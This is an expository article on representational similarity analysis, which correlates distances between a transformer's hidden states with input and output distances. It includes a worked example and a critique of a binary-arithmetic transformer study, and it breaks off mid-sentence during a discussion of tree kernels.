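# Correlating distances between a transformer's hidden states with distances between its inputs and outputs

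## What is compared, and where the method comes from

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It converts text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers, and ends with a prediction. Anyone who has the model can print out the vectors at any layer, but several thousand numbers in a row are hard to interpret. One way to study them is to measure how far apart the vectors are. A researcher feeds the model a set of inputs, measures the distance between every two of the resulting vectors, and checks whether inputs that are close together inside the model are also close in a way people can describe, such as having similar characters, representing similar quantities, or having similar answers. A correlation coefficient summarizes the agreement at each layer as a single number.

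People usually take a high correlation as a sign that the layer represents the property in question. This is sometimes right, depending on what else varied with the property and whether later layers use the arrangement of the hidden states.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model has a starting vector for each token in its vocabulary. It assigns one of these vectors to each position in the text and then updates it.

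Each layer computes two updates to that vector. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, a small network of its own, processes each position separately. Neither update replaces the vector. The layer adds both to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector at one position after layer $\ell$; $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the feed-forward step. The running sum is the residual stream. The original design, which Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, also rescales the vector after each addition. Many later models rescale only a copy that feeds into the next step, leaving the sum itself unchanged. Because each layer adds to the existing vector, hidden states one layer apart usually resemble each other, and by default one should expect a correlation to change slowly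 from layer to layer.

The original transformer had two parts, an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that produces the output one token at a time. Many later models keep only one of them. BERT, a Google model from 2018, is an encoder, and the GPT models are decoders. In an encoder, attention runs in both directions, so any hidden state can carry information from the whole text. In a decoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can depend only on those. This constrains the distances between hidden states. If a decoder is given the strings 00 and 01, one token per digit, the hidden states at the first digit are identical at every layer because the second digit cannot influence them. The distance between them is zero because of the architecture, even in an untrained model.

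### From vectors to a list of distances

A hidden state made of $d$ numbers is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two such points $x$ and $y$ is Pythagoras with more terms:

$$\sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2 + (x_2-y_2)^2 + \dots + (x_d-y_d)^2}$$

For $n$ inputs, the distances fill a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, called the distance matrix. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, a review of the same approach in brain research, explain that such a table shows which differences between stimuli a population of neurons preserves and which it discards. The diagonal is all zeros and the lower half mirrors the upper half, so only the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal are needed, which is six distances for four inputs and 499,500 for a thousand.

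The other matrix comes from outside the model. The researcher picks a reference distance, such as the difference between two numbers, and fills in the matrix for the same inputs in the same order. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, define the score as the correlation between the two matrices' upper triangles, each written as a list. This score differs from the statistic called "distance correlation", which also starts from two distance matrices but first subtracts the row and column averages from each.

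The smallest useful example has four inputs, the numbers 0 to 3 written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two natural reference distances are value distance, which is the difference between the numbers, and token distance, which is the number of positions at which the strings differ. The last two columns of the table are for two imaginary layers.

| Pair | Value distance | Token distance | States on a square | States on a rectangle |
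|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 11 | 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| 01 and 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| 01 and 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value distances average 5/3 and the token distances 4/3. Subtract the averages, multiply the two deviations pair by pair, and the products add up to 2/3. The squared deviations add up to 10/3 for value and 4/3 for token. The correlation is therefore

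$$r = \frac{2/3}{\sqrt{10/3 \times 4/3}} \approx 0.32$$

Suppose a layer places the four hidden states along a straight line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The distances between them equal the value distances, so their correlation with value distance is 1. They also have a correlation of 0.32 with token distance, although the arrangement doesn't represent the individual digits. That 0.32 comes from the inputs themselves, and any layer that arranges these four strings perfectly by value will have it.

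Another layer might put the first digit on one axis and the second digit on another, so that the hidden states form the corners of a square. Pairs that differ in one digit are then 1 apart, and pairs that differ in both are 1.41 apart, so the distance between hidden states depends only on token distance and increases with it. The two scores are swapped, with 1 for token distance and 0.32 for value distance.

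### Which changes leave the score alone

Comparing hidden states directly with the numbers is difficult because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, a number has one, and nobody can say in advance which coordinate should correspond to what. Matching coordinates is even harder between two networks, or between a network and a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, give this as their reason for moving to distance matrices. Without them, a researcher testing a computer model against brain recordings would have to decide which unit of the model goes with which recording channel. Distance matrices avoid that decision because each row and column corresponds to an input, and the inputs are the same on both sides.

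Comparing distances discards some information about the hidden states. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, goes through the possible changes to the states. Reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, or shifting it by a constant vector leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. Enlarging everything by the same factor changes all the distances in the same proportion, which does not affect a correlation. The four states on a line could therefore sit at 10, 12, 14 and 16 along a slanted direction in a thousand-dimensional space, and the score with value would still be 1.

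The score therefore cannot show which coordinates encode the number, or whether a single one does. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) make this point about neurons in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. The way each neuron responds to the stimuli determines the distances, but quite different sets of neurons can produce the same distances.

Stretching a single direction, however, changes the correlations. If we double the length of the square along the first digit's axis, the corners form a rectangle, with the distances in the last column of the table. The correlation with value rises from 0.32 to 0.62, and the correlation with token distance falls from 1 to 0.65. Yet the layer still contains the same information, since each digit remains on its own axis and a following layer could undo the stretch by halving one weight.

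Researchers disagree about whether a good measure should be sensitive to invertible linear changes in a representation. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, Raghu and colleagues wanted measures that ignore all such changes, because the next linear layer can reverse them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that these changes affect training, and that when representations have more dimensions than there are inputs, a measure that ignores the changes would treat all full-rank representations as equivalent. Correlations of Euclidean distances can change under these transformations, which is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' position. They reflect how much of the total spread a property accounts for, rather than whether the property is present at all.

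### From psychology to language models

The idea of comparing the relations among things, instead of the things themselves, comes from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed second-order isomorphism, a correspondence between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations. They argued that a person's representation of a square should be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon, though it need not itself be square. In the 1990s Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this idea, in which the visual system represents similarities among shapes and doesn't need to reconstruct the shapes themselves.

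The method came to neural networks through a debate in philosophy. Paul Churchland had suggested that two people mean similar things if their brain states occupy similar positions in a space of possible activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that no two brains have the same neurons, so there is no common space in which to compare positions. In response, Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples, measured with a spectrophotometer, into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the measurements in several ways to represent different sense organs. Then they computed the Euclidean distances among each network's hidden activations and correlated one network's distances with another's.

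Networks with the same input coding but different random starting weights correlated above 0.87. Across three of the four codings, the correlation still exceeded 0.8. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the hidden layer from one to ten units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the larger networks, those that used plain scaled measurements as inputs correlated with one another at 0.93 on average, but their hidden layers correlated with their own inputs at only 0.23. The networks had therefore rearranged the input in much the same way, rather than copying it. Cluster diagrams from the first experiment suggest that they grouped samples by colour name. In the second experiment, the correlation was only about 0.3 between networks with plain measurements and networks with the fourth coding, which numbered the samples in sequence. Laakso and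 Cottrell attributed this to shorter training.

Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, and *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts their reply in a short history of the method. One person might place dogs at "small" on a scale of size and "medium" on a scale of speed, while another places them at "small" on usefulness and "medium" on furriness. Their positions for dogs would match even though their thoughts about dogs have little in common. This objection still holds. A reference distance weakens it, because the researcher states which property the geometry should follow, but any other property that produces the same distances will score just as high.

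The paper by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini named the method RSA and made it a standard tool of neuroscience. They used it to relate functional brain scans of people looking at objects to a range of computational models. A year later Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, described how distances among responses to objects in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, correlated between humans and monkeys. The human data came from scans and the monkey data from electrodes in single cells, so the channels could not be matched one to one. He also pointed out that one of the two distance matrices can come directly from parameters of the stimuli, without a second brain or model, as it does when distances between hidden states are correlated with differences between numbers.

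Chrupała and Alishahi brought this form of RSA to networks that process strings. Others had already used RSA to compare networks with one another, among them Bouchacourt and Baroni in 2018, who studied agents playing a communication game. Chrupała and Alishahi began with arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)-(3+7)), evaluated modulo 10, and with LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a string one symbol at a time. As one would hope, a network trained to output the value of the expression had an RSA score of 0.62 with value distance and 0.05 with differences in bracketing depth, while a network trained to output the depth scored 0.01 and 0.72. But a regression fitted to the first network's hidden states predicted the value with a correlation of 0.97. Chrupała and Alishahi explain that regression picks out whatever part of the hidden state carries the value, while RSA compares the whole hidden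 state, including the parts unrelated to value.

Chrupała and Alishahi then turned to a 24-layer version of BERT, using the similarity of sentences' syntax trees as the reference. The scores peaked between layers 15 and 22 and then declined. They concluded that the last layers are increasingly devoted to things other than syntax. As with the stretched rectangle, this may mean only that syntax makes up a smaller share of the representation. Syntax may be as easy to recover at layer 24 as at layer 18, with more information of other kinds alongside it.

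The routine has changed little since. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) describe four steps: obtain an activity pattern for each stimulus, compute the distance matrices, compare them, and estimate the comparison's uncertainty. They note that one can follow these steps whether or not the patterns represent anything. In their usage, a pattern that represents something should play a part in some computation, or at least provide information about the stimulus.

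### Three comparisons that share a formula

The same correlation serves for three purposes, and it is easy to carry a conclusion from one to another where it doesn't belong.

Comparing one model with another, as Laakso and Cottrell did, shows whether two networks arrange the same inputs alike, but even a correlation of 0.93 doesn't show what that arrangement is. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparing layers within one model among the uses of RSA. This shows how much the arrangement changes between layers. For both kinds of comparison, many researchers prefer centered kernel alignment (CKA), a related score that uses similarities instead of distances. In a transformer, high agreement between neighbouring layers is partly due to the residual stream.

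Correlation is also not transitive. Suppose layer 5's distances correlate with layer 4's at 0.9, and layer 4's correlate with value distance at 0.4. Layer 5's correlation with value distance could then be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.76, so researchers have to measure it directly.

The third use, and the relevant one here, is comparing a layer with the inputs or the outputs. It requires a reference distance defined outside the model, and it is the only one of the three that connects a layer to a property we can name. Inputs and outputs do not always give different reference distances. If a model's task is to add one to a number, the distance between any two outputs equals the distance between their inputs, so correlating distances cannot show whether a layer represents the input or the output.

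## A complete analysis: binary arithmetic in a small transformer

Arithmetic suits this kind of analysis because the inputs and answers are numbers, and there are obvious ways to measure the distance between two numbers. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small transformer on binary addition and multiplication, then correlated distances at every layer to find out how it computes its answers. They concluded that the middle layers work with quantities rather than digits. For addition, the correlations support this at one layer. But the analysis uses 128 unusually easy sums, on which quite different methods of adding would be hard to tell apart.

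### The task and the network

Each input is two whole numbers from 0 to 127 with a plus or times sign between them. Each number takes seven binary digits, one token per digit, so the input is 15 tokens long. The least significant digit comes first, so 6, normally written 110, becomes 0110000. A sum has eight digits and a product has 14, in the same order.

A network that relied on similarity between strings would do badly here, because changing one digit of the input can change every digit of the answer. The strings for 126 and 127 differ in one digit, but 1 + 126 is 127, or 11111110, and 1 + 127 is 128, or 00000001, which differs in all eight digits.

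The network follows the original encoder-decoder design, with six layers in each part, hidden states of 64 numbers and 701,000 parameters. Maltoni and Ferrara trained it separately on addition and on multiplication. They used a random three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs of operands (the two numbers to be added or multiplied) for training and the other 4,096 for testing. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Addition took fewer than 50 passes through the training data (8 minutes on one graphics card) and reached 100% accuracy on the test pairs. Multiplication took about 250 passes (46 minutes) and reached 98.9%.

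Memorization can't explain these scores, since the test pairs were new to the network. Maltoni and Ferrara also measured how hard memorization would have been by keeping the same inputs and replacing the sums with random eight-digit answers. After 1,000 passes, the network reproduced 87.8% of the training answers, but its test accuracy had not improved. They inferred that the addition network had learned to compute the sum, and then investigated how it did so.

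### Two hypotheses about the method

The first candidate, which they call symbolic manipulation, is the method that a computer's processor uses. At each place $i$ there are two operand digits, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and a carry $c_i$ from the place below. The digit of the result is

$$r_i = a_i \oplus b_i \oplus c_i$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The carry to the next place is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. A table with eight rows covers every case, and the network would only have to apply it place by place.

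Their other candidate is encoding-regression-decoding. The network first converts the two strings of digits into vectors that represent the operands' values. It then computes a vector for the result's value, using a numerical function fitted to the training examples, as in ordinary regression. Finally, it converts that vector back into digits. These three phases need not correspond to the transformer's encoder and decoder.

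Maltoni and Ferrara expected the regression method to be more likely, because transformers operate on vectors and multiplying by repeated addition is a much more complicated procedure to learn than adding. Later work makes the symbolic method seem more plausible, at least for addition. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three-digit decimal sums. The first layer mostly adds digits in the same position, attention in the second layer determines where a carry belongs, and the last feed-forward step adds it. When that last step was switched off, the network still got most digits right where no carry was needed, but digits that needed a carry were usually too low by exactly one.

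Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, looked for a digit-by-digit carry algorithm in 46 small transformers trained on decimal arithmetic. All 27 highly accurate models that could add had the same set of components for this algorithm. In four models they studied more closely, swapping only the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it. These results show that small transformers can learn to carry, but they don't establish what the binary network does.

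### From 128 inputs to a table of correlations

For the distance analysis, Maltoni and Ferrara used only inputs with two equal operands, from 0 + 0 through 127 + 127. An input with two different operands has no single magnitude, so it isn't obvious how far 3 + 90 should be from 50 + 41. With equal operands, the distance between two inputs is the distance between two numbers.

The 128 inputs form 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 pairs. (The first version of the paper gives 16,256, which counts every pair twice.) Each pair has four reference distances: the token (Hamming) distance and the value distance between the operands, and the same two distances between the answers.

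The operands 63 and 64 are written as 1111110 and 0000001. Their token distance is 7, the largest possible, but their value distance is only 1. The operands 0 and 64 differ in one digit but have a value distance of 64. Over all 8,128 pairs, token distance and value distance correlate at only 0.339. This correlation corresponds to the 0.32 in the example with four numbers.

For each input, Maltoni and Ferrara took the hidden states after a given layer and joined the vectors at all token positions end to end. In the encoder this makes one vector of 15 × 64 = 960 numbers per input. They computed the Euclidean distance between every pair of these vectors, which gives 8,128 distances for each of the 12 layers, and correlated each layer's distances with each reference distance. They reported Pearson correlations, the kind computed earlier for the four numbers, and noted that Spearman correlations,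 which use ranks, were similar.

### The layer profile for addition

In the encoder very little happens. The correlation with token distance starts at 0.990 and ends at 0.963, and the correlation with value distance stays between 0.309 and 0.455. Maltoni and Ferrara took this to mean that the encoder does no significant computation, and the network did learn both tasks without the encoder's inner layers. The decoder is more interesting:

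| Decoder layer | Addition, token | Addition, value | Multiplication, input token | Multiplication, input value | Multiplication, output token | Multiplication, output value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.246 | 0.497 | 0.530 | 0.674 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.740 | 0.498 | 0.561 | 0.421 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.889 | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.295 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.582 | 0.651 | 0.301 | 0.498 |
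| 5 | 0.805 | 0.625 | 0.552 | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.541 |
| 6 | 0.962 | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.489 | 0.683 | 0.546 |

For addition, the correlation with value distance rises to 0.889 at layer 3 and then drops to 0.450 at layer 6. The correlation with token distance falls and then rises, with its minimum of 0.610 also at layer 3. Maltoni and Ferrara interpret this profile as the three phases of their hypothesis, in which the early decoder layers turn digits into values, the central layers do the regression, and the last layers turn the result back into digits.

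A correlation of 0.889 is too high for a layer that only keeps the digits separate. If a layer puts each digit on its own axis, as in the square and the rectangle of the four-number example, the distance between two hidden states depends only on which digits differ, whatever the lengths of the axes. The operands 0 and 127 differ in all seven digits, and so do 63 and 64. The layer would therefore place both pairs equally far apart, although their value distances are 127 and 1.

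This puts a ceiling on the correlation. Among all pairs that differ in the same digits, the average value distance is $2^j$, where $j$ is the highest place at which they differ, counting from 0. Over the 8,128 pairs these averages have a variance of 510, and the value distances themselves have a variance of 903. The correlation of such a layer with value distance can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{510}{903}} \approx 0.75$$

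Storing the carries on separate axes would not help, because when the operands are equal, the carries are copies of the operand's digits. Two 1s always produce a carry, and two 0s never do. Layer 3's correlation is well above 0.75, so the layer combines the digits into something closer to a single scale. This is better evidence for Maltoni and Ferrara's reading than the shape of the curve, and it counts against the simplest form of symbolic manipulation, in which every digit and carry stays separate.

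Layer 3 still contains much of the digit structure along with the value. Its correlation with token distance is 0.610, whereas a layer that represented only the value would have a correlation of 0.339. Partial correlations can estimate how much of the digit structure remains. The correlation with value distance also doesn't show that later layers use the value. Maltoni and Ferrara ran a separate erasure test for that.

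### The layer profile for multiplication

The same analysis gives a much less tidy result for multiplication. The correlation with output value distance rises from 0.378 at layer 2 to 0.546 at layer 6 and never falls, although under the hypothesis the network converts values back into digits in the last layers. The correlation with input value distance rises only from 0.530 to 0.651 before falling to 0.489. Only the correlation with output token distance follows a clear curve, falling from 0.674 to 0.295 and then rising to 0.683.

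Maltoni and Ferrara attribute the weak value profile to the shape of the function, since the answer is $N^2$ when both operands are $N$. They think the network uses a different linear approximation in each region because it cannot learn one simple regressor that works smoothly for all values. The breaks between regions would then make distances across the whole space a poor measure of similarity.

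That explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. If it is right, regression can produce a strong rise and fall in one task and almost none in another, so a flat profile is no evidence against regression, and the arch in the addition profile is weaker evidence for it.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) works out an alternative, at least for decimal numbers. Satariyan and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The best network got 89% of products right with a space token between digits and 1% without spaces. At the space just before an answer digit, the hidden state encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. They then copied that hidden state from one multiplication into another with the same column sum but a different carry.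 For one of the middle digits, the answer changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. Because the column sums matched, the hidden state might hold the carry plus the column sum rather than the carry alone, but either one is a step in long multiplication.

Nobody has shown that the binary network also arranges its carries in a ring, but a ring would also explain a weak correlation. When the carries fill most of the ring, the smallest and largest are near each other, so the network could represent the carry exactly even if its Euclidean distances correlate only weakly with differences in carry size.

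Squares also make it hard to tell whether a layer represents the operand or the answer, which multiplication, unlike addition, might otherwise show. Over these 8,128 pairs, the value distances between the operands correlate at 0.91 with those between their squares. In the table, the hidden states follow the operand's value more closely at layer 4 (0.651 against 0.498) and the product's value slightly more closely at layer 6 (0.546 against 0.489). This hints at a change from operand to product, but the evidence is weak because the two sets of distances are so strongly correlated and each cell has only one correlation, with no spread across training runs.

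### Withholding part of the data

Maltoni and Ferrara's other main argument for regression is based on gaps in the training data rather than on hidden states. A regressor tends to do badly in regions where it had no training examples. So if the network computes with values, removing a block of neighbouring values from the training data should make it less accurate, while removing a block of similar strings should not.

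They built two such blocks, each of 4,096 operand pairs, and trained new networks without them. The token block contains the pairs whose digits are closest to one particular string, in which 1s and 0s alternate. The value block contains all pairs in which both operands lie between 32 and 95, a square in the middle of the range. They repeated the experiment with nanoGPT, a decoder-only transformer with 298,000 parameters. These are the accuracies on the withheld pairs, averaged over five runs:

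| Withheld from training | Addition | Multiplication | Addition, decoder-only | Multiplication, decoder-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | about 100% |
| Token block | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Value block | 93.7% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 80.6% |

The pattern matches the prediction and is stronger in the decoder-only network. But the value block is also a special set of strings. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly the seven-digit binary numbers whose two highest digits differ: the two highest digits are 01 for 32 to 63 and 10 for 64 to 95. Withholding the block completely removes four of the 16 possible combinations of the operands' top two digits. Withholding the token block doesn't completely remove any combination of four digits, because at least 176 of the 1,024 pairs that match each combination stay in the training data.

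A network that learned its answers from small groups of digits, with no notion of value, could therefore show the same drop, so the drop does not single out regression. It is, however, evidence against the cleanest symbolic method, an exact carry table applied at each place. Even without the value block, every combination of two digits and a carry still occurs in training at every place, so a network that had learned the table would not have shown the drop. The networks in this test were also trained on reduced data, and may have learned a different method from the network whose hidden states Maltoni and Ferrara measured.

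*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports a stricter test of this kind. It uses a line of binary cells in which each cell's next state is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, the same eight-row table that gives the digit $r_i$ in binary addition. Gray withheld all direct supervision for one row of the table. Changing any single input of an XOR flips its output, so the rows most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer, and Gray proves that methods based on similarity to the training examples must get it wrong. Two-layer transformers could recover the row, but not reliably. In short training runs 8 of 80 succeeded, and in longer runs for the rows that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. They needed an indirect signal, which was available because a wrong value for the missing row spoils later predictions on which the network does get feedback.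 The binary arithmetic networks didn't face this obstacle, because sums similar to a withheld one still carry useful information about it.

Errors can also help separate the hypotheses. A network that computes a slightly wrong value and then converts it to digits should give an answer close to the right one, whereas a network that gets one digit wrong should be off by about that digit's place value, which can be large. Levy and Geva (2024) made this argument against Maltoni and Ferrara's proposal in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, using language models of the time. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Probes trained to read each decimal digit from the hidden states, as a position on a circle, recovered the full number about 91% of the time, while a probe for the number as a single value succeeded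 less than 1% of the time. Changing a digit's position on its circle produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, so the model makes some use of these circles but probably uses other information too.

This evidence is relevant to Maltoni and Ferrara's guess, at the end of their paper, that large language models learn to convert digits to values once and reuse the conversion for many tasks. It is less relevant to a 701,000-parameter network trained only on binary. Even for large models, the digit account remains incomplete. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), no earlier study of addition in large language models had found a representation that could be edited to change an answer digit so that the carry also updated correctly.

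### What equal operands leave out

Using equal operands made value distance easy to define, but it created several problems. The sum is always twice the operand, so the value distances between sums are twice those between inputs and give the same correlations. The token distances are also the same, because doubling a binary number moves its digits up one place and puts a 0 in the lowest. For example, 5 + 5 turns 1010000 into 01010000 (lowest digit first). Two sums therefore differ in exactly as many digits as their operands, and the addition table has identical entries for input and output at every layer. The peak at layer 3 could mean that the network has encoded the operand, as in the first phase of the hypothesis, or that it has already finished the regression and holds the sum. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that the two sets of correlations are the same, but their account of the three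 phases depends on distinguishing the operand from the sum, which is impossible with these inputs.

The sums are also too easy. The hardest part of addition is carrying across several places, as in 1 + 127, where the carry passes through every place. A carry travels only through places where the two operands have different digits, so when the operands are equal, every carry stops after one step. The 128 inputs are less than 1% of the possible pairs, and none of them requires a long carry. The network could answer all of them by copying one operand and shifting it one place. It was trained on every kind of sum, so it presumably doesn't use this shortcut, but the distances would not show it if it did.

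### What the decoder receives from its own output

The decoder receives each answer digit it produces as input, so when it predicts the eighth digit, it has received the first seven. For an operand added to itself, those seven are a 0 followed by the operand's six lowest digits. So the decoder's input already contains every digit of the operand except the highest.

That is enough to explain much of the start of the profile. Distances computed from these six digits alone correlate with the full token distance at 0.92 and with value distance at 0.07. For decoder layer 1, the corresponding correlations are 0.964 and 0.246. The layer's high correlation with token distance is therefore roughly what is expected from the digits fed into it, and is not evidence of a phase in which the network begins to encode the operands.

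The missing digit strongly affects the operand's value because it determines whether the operand is below 64. A layer that encoded only this digit of the operand would have a correlation of 0.70 with value distance. The jump in correlation from 0.246 at layer 1 to 0.740 at layer 2 may therefore be partly due to attention bringing in this digit from the encoder. The digit alone can't explain the correlation of 0.889 at layer 3.

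The partial answer makes the symbolic method easier too. A decoder that has the previous result digit doesn't need to follow a chain of carries from the lowest place, because it can work out the carry into the previous place directly:

$$c_{i-1} = r_{i-1} \oplus a_{i-1} \oplus b_{i-1}$$

The network uses this and the two operand digits at that place to compute the next carry, and then the next digit of the result. It can do this because it writes the lowest digit first. When Maltoni and Ferrara had the network write the highest digit first, it took far longer to learn both tasks. The order would matter less to a network that computed the whole value before writing it out.

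Maltoni and Ferrara respond by adjusting the hypothesis so that the regressor predicts one digit at a time from the two operands, the digit's position and the result so far. This fits next-token prediction much better, but it also makes regression harder to distinguish from the rival hypothesis, because a function that takes the operands' digits and the earlier result digits and returns the next digit could be a numerical approximation or the carry table itself. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small transformer adds numbers modulo a fixed number by turning them into rotations, and Maltoni and Ferrara regard this too as a learned numerical approximation. With a definition this broad, it is hard to say which layer profile would have counted against regression.

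### Comparisons missing from the table

The correlation table covers only the two trained encoder-decoder networks. Without correlations for the same architecture with random weights, we can't tell how much of each profile comes from the inputs and the architecture rather than from training. Even in an untrained network, attention mixes the vectors and the feed-forward steps transform them nonlinearly, which alone could change the correlations from layer to layer.

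The network that Maltoni and Ferrara trained on random answers would have made an even better comparison, but they used it only to show that memorization is slow. It received the same inputs, trained for far longer and had no sum to compute. If its middle layers also followed the operands' values, the rise at layer 3 would have little to do with addition. Otherwise, the case for regression would be considerably stronger.

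For the decoder-only network, they report accuracies, including those on the withheld blocks, but no distances. They present this network as evidence that their findings extend beyond the encoder-decoder design. It supports that claim for learning the two tasks and for the drop in accuracy on the value block, but they measured the rise and fall of the value correlation in only one architecture and on one task.

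## Choosing the inputs and the distances to compare against

Maltoni and Ferrara's equal operands gave the operand and the sum the same distances, so no later step of the analysis could separate the two. Which quantities researchers can use correlations to distinguish depends on the inputs and reference distances they choose before running the model.

Each reference distance is a hypothesis about what a layer represents, stated as a prediction for every pair of inputs. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) uses the name hypothesis-driven RSA for this approach. In the binary task, 64 differs from 0 in one digit and from 63 in all seven, so a layer that represents the digits should place 64 near 0, and a layer that represents value should place 64 near 63. Even the three hidden states for 0, 63 and 64 therefore give some evidence about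 which hypothesis is better.

Other sets of inputs can't answer the same question. In binary, the numbers 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127 are runs of 1s of increasing length, so the token distance between any two is the difference in their number of 1s, which equals the difference between their values of $\log_2(n+1)$. Token distance and this logarithmic value distance are therefore identical on these eight inputs, and every layer gets the same score for both. The powers of two from 1 to 64 are also useless, because any two of them differ in exactly two digits, so token distance is constant and can't correlate with anything.

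### Telling inputs from outputs

When the two operands can differ, different inputs can have the same answer. For example, (10, 50) and (30, 30) both add up to 60. As points on a plane they are about 28 apart, but the distance between their sums is 0. A layer that holds the operands should give these inputs different hidden states, while a layer that holds only the sum should give them the same one. For multiplication, (2, 60) and (10, 12) can be used in the same way, since both products are 120.

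Such pairs help, but they don't make the two hypotheses independent. Over all pairs of operands from 0 to 127, the distances between the points correlate at about 0.63 with the distances between the sums. A layer that stored the two operands on perpendicular axes without adding them would therefore still show a correlation of about 0.63 with the sum distances.

One way around this is to add a reference distance for something the task doesn't need, such as the difference between the operands. The layer that only stores operands also scores 0.63 for the difference, because replacing the second operand $B$ with $127-B$ turns sums into differences and leaves the distances between points unchanged. A layer that has begun to add should score higher for the sum than for the difference.

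### Strings, numbers and trees

The simplest distance between strings is Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings of equal length differ. It is the token distance in the binary task. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and it can be much smaller. For example, 0101010 and 1010101 differ at all seven positions, but their Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting the first 0 and adding a 1 at the end turns one into the other. Hamming distance suits fixed-width binary, where a digit's position determines its value, while ordinary decimal numbers are better compared by Levenshtein distance because it also handles numbers of different lengths, such as 99 and 100.

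Either distance can count characters or tokens. If a tokenizer has one token for 100 and another for 200, the model never receives their digits separately, and counting tokens puts any two such numbers one edit apart, which is the same problem as with the powers of two.

For numbers, the main choice is between absolute and logarithmic difference. Under absolute difference, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 901 and 902. Logarithmic difference depends on ratios, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 400 and 800. The inputs must span a wide range to distinguish the two measures, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over a narrow range such as 900 to 1000.

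Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used 26 numbers from 1 to 1000. In Llama 3 8B, the logarithmic difference between numbers explained 83% to 88% of the variance in distances between hidden states at the best-fitting layers, compared with 14% to 32% for the absolute difference. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't space numbers evenly, but weaker evidence that the spacing is specifically logarithmic. Nineteen of the 26 numbers are below 100, and the absolute difference puts them all within a tenth of the range, so it will fit badly whenever a layer keeps small numbers well apart. Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar correlations.

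The number of digits in a number also grows with its logarithm, and testing numbers on both sides of a change in digit count can reveal the effect of digit count. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli tested six models on the numbers from 4 to 20 and on numbers from 70 to 130. One reference distance was purely logarithmic, and the other added a fixed amount when two numbers differed in digit count. In the main analysis, the distance with the added amount fitted better at every layer of all six models. The average improvement was 0.02 to 0.09 around 10 and 0.16 to 0.48 around 100.

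Adding a step made the fit worse around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, and improved it by at most 0.04 around 150. Cacioli attributes the larger effect at 100 to a larger change in the written form. The narrower range may also contribute, because magnitude varies less than twofold from 70 to 130 but fivefold from 4 to 20, and less variation makes the jump easier to detect.

Sentences need a distance between structures. Chrupała and Alishahi's syntax-tree study used a tree kernel, which, as Chrupała and Alishahi explain, measures similarity by the number of tree fragments that two sentences share. One fragment might be a noun phrase made of an article and a noun. "The dog slept" and "a child laughed" share every fragment except those that include the words themselves. Larger trees have more fragments to share, so raw counts grow with sentence length. A common correction divides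 the count for two trees $a$ and $b$ by the geometric mean of each tree's count with itself:

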